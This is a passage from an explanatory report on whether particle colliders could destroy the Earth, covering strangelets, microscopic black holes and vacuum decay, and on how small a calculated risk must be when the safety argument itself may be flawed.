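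Physicists now have some reason to think that a lower vacuum exists, but also a theoretical reason to think that a collider could not trigger a decay to it. Strumia (2023) writes in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay* that the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, seems to imply that the Higgs field becomes unstable at very high values. To start the decay, about 1,000 Higgs bosons (the particles associated with this field) would have to overlap. Strumia finds that a violent collision is exponentially unlikely to produce this overlap, about as unlikely as the vacuum is to decay by itself. Earlier estimates of how many high-energy collisions happen in nature counted only those in open space, and he thinks that far more happen where cosmic rays originate.

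### Strangelets

The public controversy over RHIC began in 1999, when *Scientific American* described the machine and readers wrote in with concerns. One of them, Walter Wagner, who later went to court to stop the LHC, asked whether RHIC could make a small black hole. Frank Wilczek, a theoretical physicist, replied that this was not credible. He added that the collisions might produce "strangelets", but called a disaster implausible. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, points out the irony that the strangelet scare seems to have started with a physicist trying to calm fears about black holes. Wilczek then became one of the four reviewers.

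Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, called up and down. Two identical quarks cannot occupy the same state, so in very dense matter many of them must occupy high-energy states. If some turn into a third kind, strange quarks, they can occupy low-energy states of their own. But strange quarks are heavier, so making them takes energy, and physicists cannot calculate the net effect on energy precisely. Arnold Bodmer in 1971 and Edward Witten in 1984 suggested that the resulting "strange matter" might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. A strangelet is a small lump of it. Even if strange matter is more stable, an ordinary nucleus would not readily turn into it, because many quarks would have to change at the same moment.

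Busza and colleagues list four conditions for danger, and think that each is unlikely to hold:

1. Strange matter must be stable without the enormous pressure inside a neutron star. Astronomers and experimenters have searched for it and found none.
2. It must also last long enough in very small lumps, since a collider could make nothing larger. Surface effects should make small lumps fall apart.
3. A collision must actually produce such a lump. Theory suggests that this is less likely at RHIC than at the lower energies of earlier machines.
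4. The lump must have a negative charge. Equal numbers of the three quarks would be neutral, but the heavier strange quarks should be slightly scarce, which makes the charge positive.

The strangelet must then come to rest without breaking up and keep growing. Whether it can grow depends on its charge. A negative strangelet would attract a nucleus, absorb part of it and become positive, then capture electrons until it was negative again and could attract another nucleus. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) calculates that it would sink to the centre of the Earth once it weighed about a third of a billionth of a gram. The whole planet might end up as a ball about 100 metres in radius. A positive strangelet would not grow this way, because it would surround itself with electrons, like any other nucleus, and repel nearby nuclei.

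Busza and colleagues knew of nothing that would stop a dangerous strangelet from growing, but they thought the theoretical case against a collider producing one was sufficient by itself. Several independent arguments would all have to be wrong for a disaster to happen. Dar and two colleagues, all at CERN, did not think theory could settle the matter and looked for evidence that did not depend on it.

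### Why the Moon's survival is not enough

The Moon's survival is the obvious evidence for safety, but it does not rule out danger from a slow-moving strangelet. The Moon has no atmosphere, so cosmic rays strike nuclei of iron and other elements in its surface. When a cosmic ray hits a nucleus at rest, anything created midway between the two in speed moves forward at almost the speed of light. A strangelet would probably be about as fragile as a nucleus, which has a fair chance of surviving a collision only below about a tenth of the speed of light. A fast strangelet would therefore break up in the lunar soil before it could stop and start to grow.

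At RHIC, two beams of equal energy meet head-on, so a strangelet created in a collision could be almost at rest. It could leave the detector, stop in a magnet or a concrete wall, and survive. An earlier CERN experiment, NA50, recorded as many collisions of lead nuclei as RHIC would produce in a hundred years, but it is less reassuring than it looks because it fired a single beam at a fixed target, and at lower energy.

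Most theorists expected strangelets, if they could form at all, to come mainly from fragments of the original nuclei. Some fragments of a nucleus struck on the Moon would be slow, so the Moon's survival would still be evidence of safety. Dar and colleagues nevertheless assumed the worst case, in which every strangelet forms in the middle of the collision. They looked for natural collisions like those at RHIC and found them in space, where two cosmic rays of nearly equal energy occasionally meet head-on. Such a collision could leave a slow strangelet drifting in the gas between the stars.

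They let *p* be the chance that one RHIC collision makes a slow strangelet. From the number of heavy cosmic rays, they calculated that about $10^{-41}p$ slow strangelets would have accumulated in each cubic centimetre of the galaxy over 10 billion years. A star like the Sun forms from about $10^{57}$ cubic centimetres of gas, so it would contain on average $10^{16}p$ strangelets. A typical galaxy has about 25 billion stars, so strangelets would destroy an average of about $2.5\times10^{16}p$ stars per year in it over 10 billion years.

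A star turning into strange matter would probably look like a supernova, the explosion of a dying star. A typical galaxy has at most about five supernovae in a thousand years, and astronomers would have noticed if a new kind had added half as many again. Therefore

$$2.5\times10^{16}\,p < 2.5\times10^{-3}, \quad\text{so}\quad p < 10^{-19}$$

The calculated chance of a disaster at RHIC is below 2 in 100 million, assuming 20 billion collisions a year for ten years. If stars changed too slowly to look like supernovae, the extra light would still be visible, but on the most pessimistic assumptions the upper limit rises to 2 in a million.

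Dar and colleagues concluded that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. This was a mistake, as Kent told them in January 2000. If *p* were exactly at their limit, RHIC would take 500 million years on average to produce one dangerous strangelet. Their result rules out a high risk in the first few years but is compatible with a high probability of disaster over the full 500 million years.

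Dar and colleagues were more careful about the LHC, which was also going to collide lead nuclei, at about 30 times RHIC's energy. Cosmic rays of that energy are so much rarer that the safety margin shrank by a factor of about 50,000. For a similar number of collisions, the same reasoning would have shown only that the risk over ten years was below about 1 in 1,000. They advised physicists to lower this limit or rely more on theory. It would be reasonable to assume that iron nuclei produce strangelets at least as readily as lead nuclei, which would lower the limit by a factor of about 100 billion.

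### What the RHIC reviewers withdrew

Busza and colleagues did use the Moon, but they allowed for strangelets that break up. At the energy of Brookhaven's older accelerator, about $10^{28}$ collisions between iron nuclei have taken place on the Moon in five billion years. The reviewers assumed that a strangelet was a million times less likely to survive there than at RHIC, which leaves the equivalent of $10^{22}$ collisions. RHIC's planned total of $2\times10^{11}$ is a tiny fraction of this. The limit becomes much weaker if only higher energies or heavier nuclei can make strangelets:

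| Collisions assumed able to make dangerous strangelets | Limit on the risk from ten years of RHIC |
|---|---|
| Iron with iron, at the older accelerator's energy | 2 in 100 billion |
| Gold with iron, at the older accelerator's energy | 2 in a million |
| Iron with iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gold with iron, at RHIC's energy | None |

"Gold" here includes other nuclei of similar weight. In the last row, the Moon has had the equivalent of only about as many collisions as RHIC would produce, so its survival is almost no evidence that RHIC is safe. The reviewers relied mainly on the first row because they believed that strangelets are more likely to form at lower energies and that iron is a reasonable substitute for gold.

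These figures come from the revised report of 2000. The limits in the original were ten times weaker, but the reviewers still described the two middle cases as leaving "a comfortable margin of error" and the supernova limit as 100 million times lower than safety required. Kent objected that at a risk 100 million times higher, the collider would probably have destroyed the Earth within a few years, which nobody could call safe. In the revision, the reviewers dropped these reassurances and said that they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable.

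The reviewers also admitted a loophole in the supernova argument. Suppose a strangelet lives longer than a ten-millionth of a second but far less than the millions of years a star takes to form. At RHIC it would have time to stop and start growing, but in space it would decay before any star could absorb it. The Moon's survival counts against such a strangelet, unless strangelets form only in the middle of a collision or only when gold nuclei collide at RHIC's energy. Both limits therefore fail only under a combination of special assumptions, and making those assumptions does not make the danger more likely. Still, the reviewers conceded that, in the worst case, observation alone provided no fully satisfactory limit.

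According to Kent, the American government had approved the experiments partly because of the original report. He knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek approval again, and in April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the old version. The physics conclusion did not change, since the reviewers had always found the theory compelling, but the public had heard that the evidence from cosmic rays was reassuring enough on its own. Kent also asked how small a risk would be acceptable. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, added that any estimate of the risk holds only if the argument behind it is sound.

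RHIC began operating in 2000. Eight years later, another group of physicists, Ellis, Giudice, Mangano and colleagues (2008), found in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* that RHIC's data strengthened the case against strangelets. In one respect, these data are better evidence than the Moon's survival, because they come from head-on collisions of heavy nuclei.

### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

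A black hole forms when enough mass is squeezed into a small enough space. The RHIC reviewers measured how close a collision comes to this with the ratio

$$\frac{2GM}{Rc^2}$$

where *M* is the mass, *R* is the size of the region containing it, *G* is Newton's constant and *c* is the speed of light. The ratio must reach 1. Even with deliberately exaggerated figures, they got $10^{-22}$, which they thought so small that there was no point in refining the estimate.

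They had assumed that gravity follows its familiar law at very short distances. In some theories, space has extra dimensions that are too small to notice, and gravity becomes much stronger at distances smaller than these dimensions. If so, the LHC might make microscopic black holes. By 2002, physicists were calling colliders "black hole factories". In *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), Johnson observes that advances in string theory undermined the assumptions Wilczek had relied on to dismiss black holes. The cosmic-ray argument was less vulnerable to such changes in theory, because if accelerators could make black holes, collisions in nature would make them too.

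For a collider's black hole to harm the Earth, extra dimensions of space must exist and make it possible for the collider to produce black holes. The black hole must then last, stay inside the Earth, and grow fast enough to do harm before the Sun dies. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) built their case by supposing in turn that each of their safety arguments failed, and looking for another that would still work.

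Physicists first argued that any black hole a collider produced would evaporate. Stephen Hawking calculated in the 1970s that black holes emit radiation and lose mass, and one this small should vanish in about $10^{-27}$ seconds. Giddings and Mangano acknowledged that Hawking's original derivation relied on assumptions that seem invalid, though other physicists have reached the same result in different ways. Quantum theory also gives a more general reason to expect evaporation, because a heavy object decays into lighter ones unless a conserved quantity prevents it, and none would prevent the decay of a black hole made from ordinary particles. But nobody has observed a black hole evaporating, and a few theorists have questioned whether all black holes do.

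Suppose that black holes are stable. Most would form from colliding quarks, so many would start with an electric charge. Any charged object loses energy as it passes through matter. Giddings and Mangano calculated that the Earth would stop charged black holes made by cosmic rays up to a mass of about 7 TeV (physicists express mass as energy), and that the Sun would stop even those well above 100 TeV. Both have survived for billions of years, so stable charged black holes must be harmless.

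This argument would fail for a black hole that lost its charge but not its mass. A hole is expected to lose charge when the strong electric field around it creates pairs of particles, one of which cancels the charge. This process follows from quantum principles much like those behind evaporation, so Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory that allowed one without the other. But they could not strictly rule out such a theory, because the pairs form outside the hole's edge, while evaporation involves the edge itself.

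A neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray would interact only through gravity and fly straight through the Earth or even the Sun, but a few made at a collider might be slow enough to stay. The same problem arises with strangelets. For black holes, Giddings and Mangano solved it by considering denser stars. A white dwarf, the burnt-out core of a star, packs about the mass of the Sun into the size of the Earth, and neutron stars are denser still. A particle crossing a heavy white dwarf meets roughly five million times as much matter as one crossing the Earth.

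They also had to work out how fast a trapped hole would grow. If it moves at speed *v* through matter of density *ρ*, and captures everything within a distance $r_c$, it gains mass at the rate

$$\frac{dM}{dt} = \pi r_c^2\,\rho\,v$$

At first $r_c$ is smaller than an atom, because the hole must overcome the electric forces that hold each nucleus in place. Its later growth depends mainly on the crossover radius, which is how far the extra-strong gravity extends. This radius is measured in ångströms. One ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the size of an atom.

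For the Earth, physicists assumed that black holes would grow as fast as possible. Even then, a black hole with a crossover radius below about 200 ångströms would need longer than the Sun's natural lifetime to do any damage. For dense stars, they assumed the slowest possible growth and found that black holes with a crossover radius above about 15 ångströms would have destroyed stars known to be at least a billion years old. Together, the two arguments cover every possible crossover radius, and they overlap between about 15 and 200 ångströms.

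Giddings and Mangano made pessimistic assumptions about the cosmic rays too, supposing that most were heavy nuclei, which are less effective than protons at making black holes. They also allowed for the magnetic fields of dense stars, which can reduce cosmic rays' energy before they arrive. For neutron stars, whose fields are strong, they considered black holes that form on a companion star and pass through the field unhindered because they are neutral.

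The most prominent published objection came from the physicist Rainer Plaga. His *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (2008) considered black holes that evaporate slowly, whereas Giddings and Mangano had tested ones that never evaporate. Plaga complained that Giddings and Mangano had ignored a different way of calculating evaporation, published by Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms. They replied in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008) that Plaga's scenario was inconsistent.

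Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, note that even if unknown physics keeps a tiny black hole from evaporating quickly, Hawking's calculation should apply once the hole has gained some mass. The hole would then evaporate faster than it could grow. This argument relies more on theory than the evidence from white dwarfs does.

The LHC review reached the same conclusion as Giddings and Mangano about stable black holes, but Mangano worked at CERN and co-wrote both papers, so the papers are not independent checks. The most useful independent work came later, when Sokolov and Pshirkov, two physicists in Moscow, repeated and partly corrected the calculation for a more powerful machine.

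### Would the argument cover a larger collider?

Physicists have proposed a Future Circular Collider that could reach 100 TeV, about seven times the LHC's design energy. When a cosmic-ray proton hits a stationary proton, the energy available in the collision grows only with the square root of the cosmic-ray proton's energy, so it needs about 50 times as much energy to match the new collider as to match the LHC. Cosmic rays with that much energy are rare. Their composition also matters, because a nucleus's energy is divided among its protons and neutrons, and each of the 56 in an iron nucleus has only a small share.

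Sokolov and Pshirkov found that the earlier method had missed some of the black holes the Earth would trap, because it assumed they all had the lowest possible mass. They repeated the analysis at 100 TeV. With more than two extra dimensions, a hole would take longer than the lifetime of the Solar System to consume the Earth, and a single extra dimension would be dangerous only if its properties were very finely tuned. The main case to examine was therefore two extra dimensions, where growth could take as little as a few hundred thousand years.

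Sokolov and Pshirkov could rule out stable charged black holes. A white dwarf would have trapped at least one during its life if more than about 1 in 70,000 of the relevant cosmic rays were protons, and the measured proportion is higher. For neutral black holes, the result depends on the energy at which gravity becomes strong in the theory. The survival of white dwarfs rules out danger if this energy is below 7.3 TeV, and the collider could not make black holes if it is above about 14 TeV. Sokolov and Pshirkov acknowledged a loophole for some values in between, which further observations could close. The loophole matters only if black holes somehow lose their charge but do not evaporate.

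The composition of the most energetic cosmic rays is still uncertain. The Czech Academy of Sciences' *High-energy cosmic rays dominated by heavy METALS* (2025) reports that a team led by Jakub Vícha has proposed that heavy nuclei dominate these rays, with iron perhaps playing a crucial part. If this is right, the limits from neutron stars become weaker, because Sokolov and Pshirkov found that they depend strongly on the share of protons. The white-dwarf limit is less sensitive to that share. It was 7.3 TeV with the average composition measured at the time, and would have been 7.4 TeV if every particle had been a proton.

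### Where nature has not done the experiment

The cosmic-ray argument can also cover dangers nobody has thought of. If a collision in a laboratory could start an unknown catastrophe, a similar collision in space should have started it too. The LHC reviewers said that their method would apply to other exotic phenomena that might raise concern in future. But two collisions of equal energy can have different consequences if the debris moves at different speeds, as with strangelets and neutral black holes. Physicists can correct for this only if they know roughly what the debris might be, so the simplest version of the argument might not rule out an unknown product that is dangerous only when slow.

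The argument also fails when people arrange matter in a way that nature never does. Strumia speculates that someone could trigger vacuum decay by sending about 1,000 Higgs bosons inwards as a carefully shaped wave. Random collisions almost never produce that arrangement, so the survival of the universe is little evidence that creating it would be safe. Creating such a wave is far beyond present technology. *Destroying the universe*, an online forum post, gives a rough guess of about 25 per cent for the chance that an advanced civilisation could deliberately destroy the vacuum by some method, but considers it very unlikely with the resources of the Solar System.

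Ultracold matter is a more ordinary example. Laboratories cool atoms to less than a billionth of a degree above absolute zero, while the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang keeps most of space at about 2.7 degrees. No natural process is known to produce anything as cold, so physicists have no equivalent of the Moon to examine. They have to rely instead on an argument like the one Bethe made in 1946, that theory describes low-energy processes best. They can also start with a few atoms and work upwards, which is reassuring unless larger samples behave in some new way, as larger clouds of natural gas once did.

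## How small must a calculated risk be, and how far can the calculation be trusted?

The physicists who reviewed the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) calculated upper limits on the chance that it would destroy the Earth, but nobody had agreed how low such a limit needed to be. Kent argued in 2003 that a limit can sound tiny and still be far too high when everyone's life is at stake. Ord and colleagues added in 2008 that the argument used to calculate a risk may contain a mistake, and that the chance of a mistake is often much larger than the calculated risk.

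### Counting expected deaths

Kent multiplied each limit by the world's population, then about six billion, to get the expected number of deaths. This is an average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. The main limit from the supernova argument, 2 in 100 million, allows up to 120 expected deaths. The weakest limit that the RHIC reviewers derived from the Moon's survival, 1 in 100,000, allows 60,000. (Kent at first gave double this figure because of a copying error, which he corrected in 2015.)

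A 2 in 100 million chance of dying, roughly an American's chance of being killed by a shark in any given year, seems too small for an individual to worry about. Kent nevertheless thought society should measure the risk by expected deaths. He relied on two standard principles of risk analysis, that losing many lives is at least as bad, per life, as losing one, and that reasonable people do not prefer a gamble to a certain loss of the same average size. Together these imply that a 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as certainly killing 120 people. Kent was sure that politicians would never have approved RHIC if they had known it would kill exactly 120 people, and guessed that most people would set the maximum somewhere below ten. Álvaro De Rújula, one of the three physicists behind the supernova argument, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the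 limit on the risk by the world's population.

By this measure, a risk is negligible only if the expected number of deaths is well below one, which means a probability well below 1.6 in 10 billion. Kent found a stricter standard in British radiation policy. The National Radiological Protection Board wanted operators of nuclear waste sites to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it was below one in a million per year. Such an accident would typically kill fewer than ten people, and Kent assumed five. A danger to six billion people causes no more expected deaths than this if its probability is below about

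$$10^{-6}\times\frac{5}{6\times10^{9}}\approx10^{-15}\ \text{per year}$$

Kent went further by counting future generations. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, with a population of ten billion and a lifespan of a hundred years, there will be $10^{17}$ future lives. That is about ten million times the present population, so the limit on acceptable risk falls to $10^{-22}$ per year. Kent admitted that this step was controversial, since it is unclear who suffers the loss when people are never born.

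One weakness of the comparison with radiation is that regulators may demand a very low risk from waste sites partly because it is affordable, and society might accept a higher risk for something it values more. Kent thought this objection partly fair, since collider research might one day save lives. But he pointed out that defenders of the research would then have to argue that its benefits justified the risk, and they had instead called the risk negligible.

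Some people at CERN and Brookhaven preferred an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, about one in a billion per year. This limit is a million times more lenient than Kent's radiation standard. Kent replied that the far larger number of deaths from natural causes would not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 people a year.

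### A limit is not an estimate

The figure of 60,000 is an upper limit rather than a forecast, because the cosmic-ray argument only counts against risks above a certain level. It doesn't show how far below that level the true risk lies, and if current physics is right, the risk is zero. Kent advised anyone relying on a limit alone to ask whether they would go ahead if they knew the risk was exactly that high. If not, they need further evidence.

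The limits from the Moon are also less certain than they appear. They correspond to a risk at which the Moon would have met one dangerous strangelet, on average, during its lifetime. At that level of risk, it would still have had a 37 per cent chance of meeting none, so its survival is only weak evidence against a risk of that size. Limits with 95 per cent confidence would be about three times higher.

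In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, Kent (2026) recalls "much resistance from colleagues" even to the basic point that a risk should be judged by its consequences as well as its probability. He believes the physicists' original reassurances would face much stronger opposition today, and credits research centres in Cambridge and Oxford with the change.

### When the argument may be wrong

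Suppose that experts put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues observe that this is really the chance of a catastrophe if the experts' argument is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the soundness of the argument. The argument is either sound or unsound, so the total probability is

$$P(X)=P(A)\,P(X\mid A)+P(\neg A)\,P(X\mid \neg A)$$

Here the vertical bar means "given" and ¬ means "not". The experts have supplied only $P(X\mid A)$. Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument looks very solid, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that even if it is flawed the chance of catastrophe is only 1 in 1,000. Then

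$$P(X)=0.999\times10^{-9}+10^{-3}\times10^{-3}\approx10^{-6}$$

The result is about one in a million, a thousand times the experts' figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so refining the original calculation would hardly help. If the experts declared the catastrophe impossible, as Bethe did with atmospheric ignition, the first term would be zero and the total would still be about one in a million.

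Allowing for error in the calculation matters only when the calculated risk is very small. If the experts had put the risk at 10 per cent, a similar allowance might raise it to 10.001 per cent.

Ord and colleagues argue that a mistake in an estimate close to zero is more likely to have made the risk look too low than too high, because almost any other value is higher. Scott Alexander's *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010) explains this more fully. If a computer model gives a politician a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning an election, and the model turns out to be broken, we should move back towards what we believed before we saw it, which might be 50 per cent and is certainly not even closer to 100. Alexander allows for exceptions such as a lottery with a billion players. Each player starts with a one in a billion chance, and a rigged draw is no more likely to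 favour one player than another.

### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into three. To predict whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, astronomers start with a theory of gravity. They build a model from it by deciding which bodies to include and measuring their positions, speeds and masses. Then they calculate the asteroid's path. The argument is sound only if the theory (*T*) and the model (*M*) are accurate enough for the purpose and the calculation (*C*) is correct:

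$$P(A)=P(T)\,P(M\mid T)\,P(C)$$

Calculations often fail for simple reasons. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. A search routine in the standard Java software library had a bug that went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very long lists. The Castle Bravo error was instead in the model, because the designers left out an important reaction of lithium-7.

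Ord and colleagues chose Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth as their example of a failure of theory. Kelvin calculated that the planet would have taken 20 to 40 million years to cool to its present state, which is about a hundredth of its true age. He did not know about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from within. On this account, nobody could have found the mistake by checking his model or his arithmetic.

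But American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* argues that Kelvin's main mistake was to assume that heat moves through the Earth's interior only by slow conduction, not his ignorance of radioactivity. John Perry, one of Kelvin's assistants, pointed out that the Earth could be much older if its interior carries heat more efficiently, for example because hot material circulates. Perry published this in *Nature* in 1895, the year before radioactivity was discovered. According to John Lienhard, an engineer at the University of Houston, Perry calculated an age of two or three billion years, and Kelvin dismissed him.

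If so, Kelvin's error was mainly in his model, since physicists already understood how moving fluids carry heat. This makes the case more useful as a warning about safety reviews, because someone found the mistake using what was known at the time, and Kelvin, the leading expert, was too confident to accept it.

### How often do scientific arguments fail?

Ord and colleagues used journal retractions to estimate roughly how often published papers are flawed. A study of the medical literature found about 6 retractions per 100,000 papers, but estimated that the figure would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. For errors of arithmetic, they looked at hospitals, where staff have every reason to be careful, and found that 1 to 2 per cent of drug administrations involved a wrong dose. They assumed that risk analysts do better, though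 not enormously better, and considered a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake in each simple calculation reasonable.

Small chances of error add up in a long argument. The supernova argument for RHIC has around 30 steps. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3 per cent, which is 150,000 times the limit the argument sets on the risk.

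Retractions are a poorer guide to honest error now than they were in 2008. An American report from 2026 found that journals had retracted less than 0.22 per cent of the articles from any single year, according to UA.News' *National Academies call for faster research corrections and retractions*. Most retractions involve misconduct. The Conversation's *The ‘publish or perish’ mentality is fuelling research paper retractions* attributes only about 6 per cent of the past decade's retractions to genuine mistakes, whereas Ord and colleagues cited 62 per cent for 1982 to 2002. Multiplying the two recent figures suggests that journals retract at most about 1 paper in 7,500 for an honest mistake.

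Many mistakes never lead to a retraction, or lead to one only years later. *AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes a 2004 paper in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most respected journals in the field. A counterexample to the paper's main result dates from 2006, but the journal did not retract the paper until 2023.

Researchers who search papers directly find far more errors. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used an AI system to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, in 2,500 published AI papers. The system flagged an average of 4.7 per paper. Depending on where the papers appeared, 24 to 36 per cent had at least one mistake that might affect the results or mislead readers. When people checked 316 of the flagged mistakes, they confirmed 83 per cent. The system also missed 40 per cent of the errors planted to test it, so the true number may be higher.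 *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 50 physics calculations from experts working in their own fields. In several cases where an AI's answer seemed wrong, the experts found a subtle error in their own solution.

However, most mistakes do not overturn a conclusion. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues translated the main theorems of 50 recent papers into a language that a computer can check (*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, 2026). Seven were false as printed, nearly always because the mathematicians had left out a trivial assumption. With the statements repaired, other groups had produced computer-checked proofs of 40 of the 50 by October 2026.

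Judging a safety argument requires an estimate of its failure rate, the chance that it contains a mistake serious enough to undermine the claim of safety. Nobody has measured this rate. A figure of 1 in 1,000 is plainly too optimistic as the chance that a long argument contains any mistake, but it is more defensible as the chance that the conclusion rests on a serious one. For the safety assessment of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, suggests something like 1 in 10 or 1 in 100.

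### The formula applied to the Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues did not try to calculate the risk from the LHC. They asked what someone would have to believe in order to accept it. For illustration, they supposed that society would tolerate up to 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the total probability of disaster must then satisfy

$$P(X)\le\frac{1000}{6.5\times10^{9}}\approx1.5\times10^{-7}$$

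The part of this probability that comes from a flawed argument must be at least as small. Ord and colleagues made what they considered a generous assumption, that the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being seriously wrong. The chance of disaster if it was wrong would then have to be below

$$\frac{1.5\times10^{-7}}{10^{-4}}=0.15\%$$

They thought it overconfident to claim such a low figure without a substantial argument, and concluded that the LHC safety report should not be the final word. With Johnson's more pessimistic 1 in 100 chance of a flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below about 1 in 65,000. Kent's radiation standard is much harder to meet. Even with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 1 in 100 billion per year of operation.

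The result therefore depends on $P(X\mid\neg A)$, which Ord and colleagues call the most difficult quantity to estimate. Alexander suggests asking what we would believe if we had never heard the safety argument. Before any review, physicists had reasons to think that a disaster was unlikely. For example, a dangerous strangelet requires several speculative conditions to hold at once, and 0.15 per cent is not obviously too low a probability for that combination. But these reasons amount to another safety argument, which could also be wrong.

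The answer also depends on the kind of flaw. If an arithmetic slip made a limit a thousand times too low, a safety margin of a million would still be enough. People would be much less sure of that margin if the flaw were a basic misunderstanding of gravity at short distances. The formula covers both kinds of flaw with a single probability, but a useful answer would have to separate them.

In the known cases, the claim of safety still held after a flaw was corrected. RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that its safety review had treated our own survival as evidence of safety. They corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. This is mildly reassuring, but the sample is small, and if a flaw had caused human extinction, nobody would be left to record it.

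### Does the argument prove too much?

If no argument is completely reliable, nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues argue that this is no reason to avoid such everyday actions. There is no plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so disaster seems just as likely to follow from *not* dropping it, and the two tiny risks cancel out. The risks of running a collider and of not running it do not obviously cancel, because physicists have described specific ways in which running it might be disastrous.

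This reply is stronger when the probability of catastrophe is higher. Kent acknowledged that a collider might contribute to a discovery that saved a great many lives, and that the chance of this need not be small compared with $10^{-15}$. A specific danger with a probability of one in ten million may well outweigh such vague hopes, but at $10^{-15}$ it is hard to see how anyone could tell whether it does.

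Ord and colleagues also considered the chance that their own reasoning was mistaken. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that it is wrong and that people should take experts' figures at face value. In the earlier example, the probability becomes

$$0.9\times10^{-9}+0.1\times10^{-6}\approx10^{-7}$$

This is still a hundred times the experts' figure. Someone who gives the method only a 10 per cent chance of being right should therefore estimate a risk within about a factor of ten of the method's answer.

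A more serious worry is that tiny probabilities of enormous harm could come to dominate every decision. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, a name from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) presents it as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet. In return, he promises to come back the next day and use magic to give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that this is true, so the expected gain is 100 happy days. The money in his wallet is worth only one such day, so he hands it over. If Pascal had named a lower probability, the mugger could have offset it by promising more days.

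The online essay *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* suggests that some probabilities are too small to count, though it says any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. The economist Robin Hanson proposed instead that people should give less credence to any claim that they personally can affect a vast number of others. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that such a penalty might lead people to dismiss claims probable enough to deserve attention. Physicists at a collider might make that mistake, because if the danger were real, they too would be able to affect a vast number of others.

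The collider case is more like Pascal's mugging when we add $10^{17}$ future lives and demand a risk limit of $10^{-22}$ than when we count only people now alive. The number of people now alive is fixed, so nobody can inflate it to offset our doubts, and regulators already deal with risks of one in a million. Kent now accepts part of this worry. He writes in his 2026 essay that before acting on such a product of probability and impact, we need a minimum probability, a maximum impact, and a search for other possibilities that might matter as much or more.

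### When a second argument helps

A second argument for the same conclusion can reduce the doubt left by the first, though it can't remove it entirely. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million. Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano for building their case about black holes this way.

Two arguments give much less protection if they share an assumption. If one in ten failures of the first argument would also make the second fail, the chance that both fail is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher than if they were independent. Giddings and Mangano's first two arguments, about evaporation and charge, overlap in this way. Their third, from the survival of dense stars, is more independent, although it still depends on a theory of how black holes grow. Kent gave a similar warning about strangelets.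 The limits from the Moon and the stars depend on assumptions about how strangelets form and move, so if the theory is wrong, the limits may be wrong too.

The same applies to people who check an argument. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises trials in which peer reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted in manuscripts. An error that is hard for one reviewer to see is usually hard for the others, so adding reviewers helps less than it would if their chances of finding it were independent. With independent chances of 30 per cent each, ten reviewers would all miss an error only 3 per cent of the time. AI checkers have the same problem. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a draft proof that passed twelve rounds of AI checks before a different system found a mistake.

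Redoing a calculation may expose errors that rereading it would miss. Huang (2026), in *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale*, had an AI system redo the calculations in 111 published physics papers. The system raised 88 substantive concerns about the papers' methods, 85 of them only after it ran a calculation. Huang asked it to reproduce the papers, not to criticise them, so a reader looking for faults might have found more without calculating. Still, Sokolov and Pshirkov also corrected the earlier black-hole analysis by redoing it.

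## Could a self-replicating machine or organism spread beyond control?

Physicists can defend a collider by pointing to similar collisions in nature, but the history of life offers less reassurance about new things that copy themselves. Ordinary bacteria have multiplied for billions of years without consuming the planet, partly because viruses, predators and competitors kill them in huge numbers, and animals and plants have immune defences against them. Two inventions that nobody has made might escape these checks. One is a microscopic machine that builds copies of itself out of whatever it finds, a danger nicknamed "grey goo". The other is mirror life, meaning organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in all known life.

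### What stops a doubling population

A population that keeps doubling grows from a mass *m* to a mass *M* in

$$n=\log_2\frac{M}{m}$$

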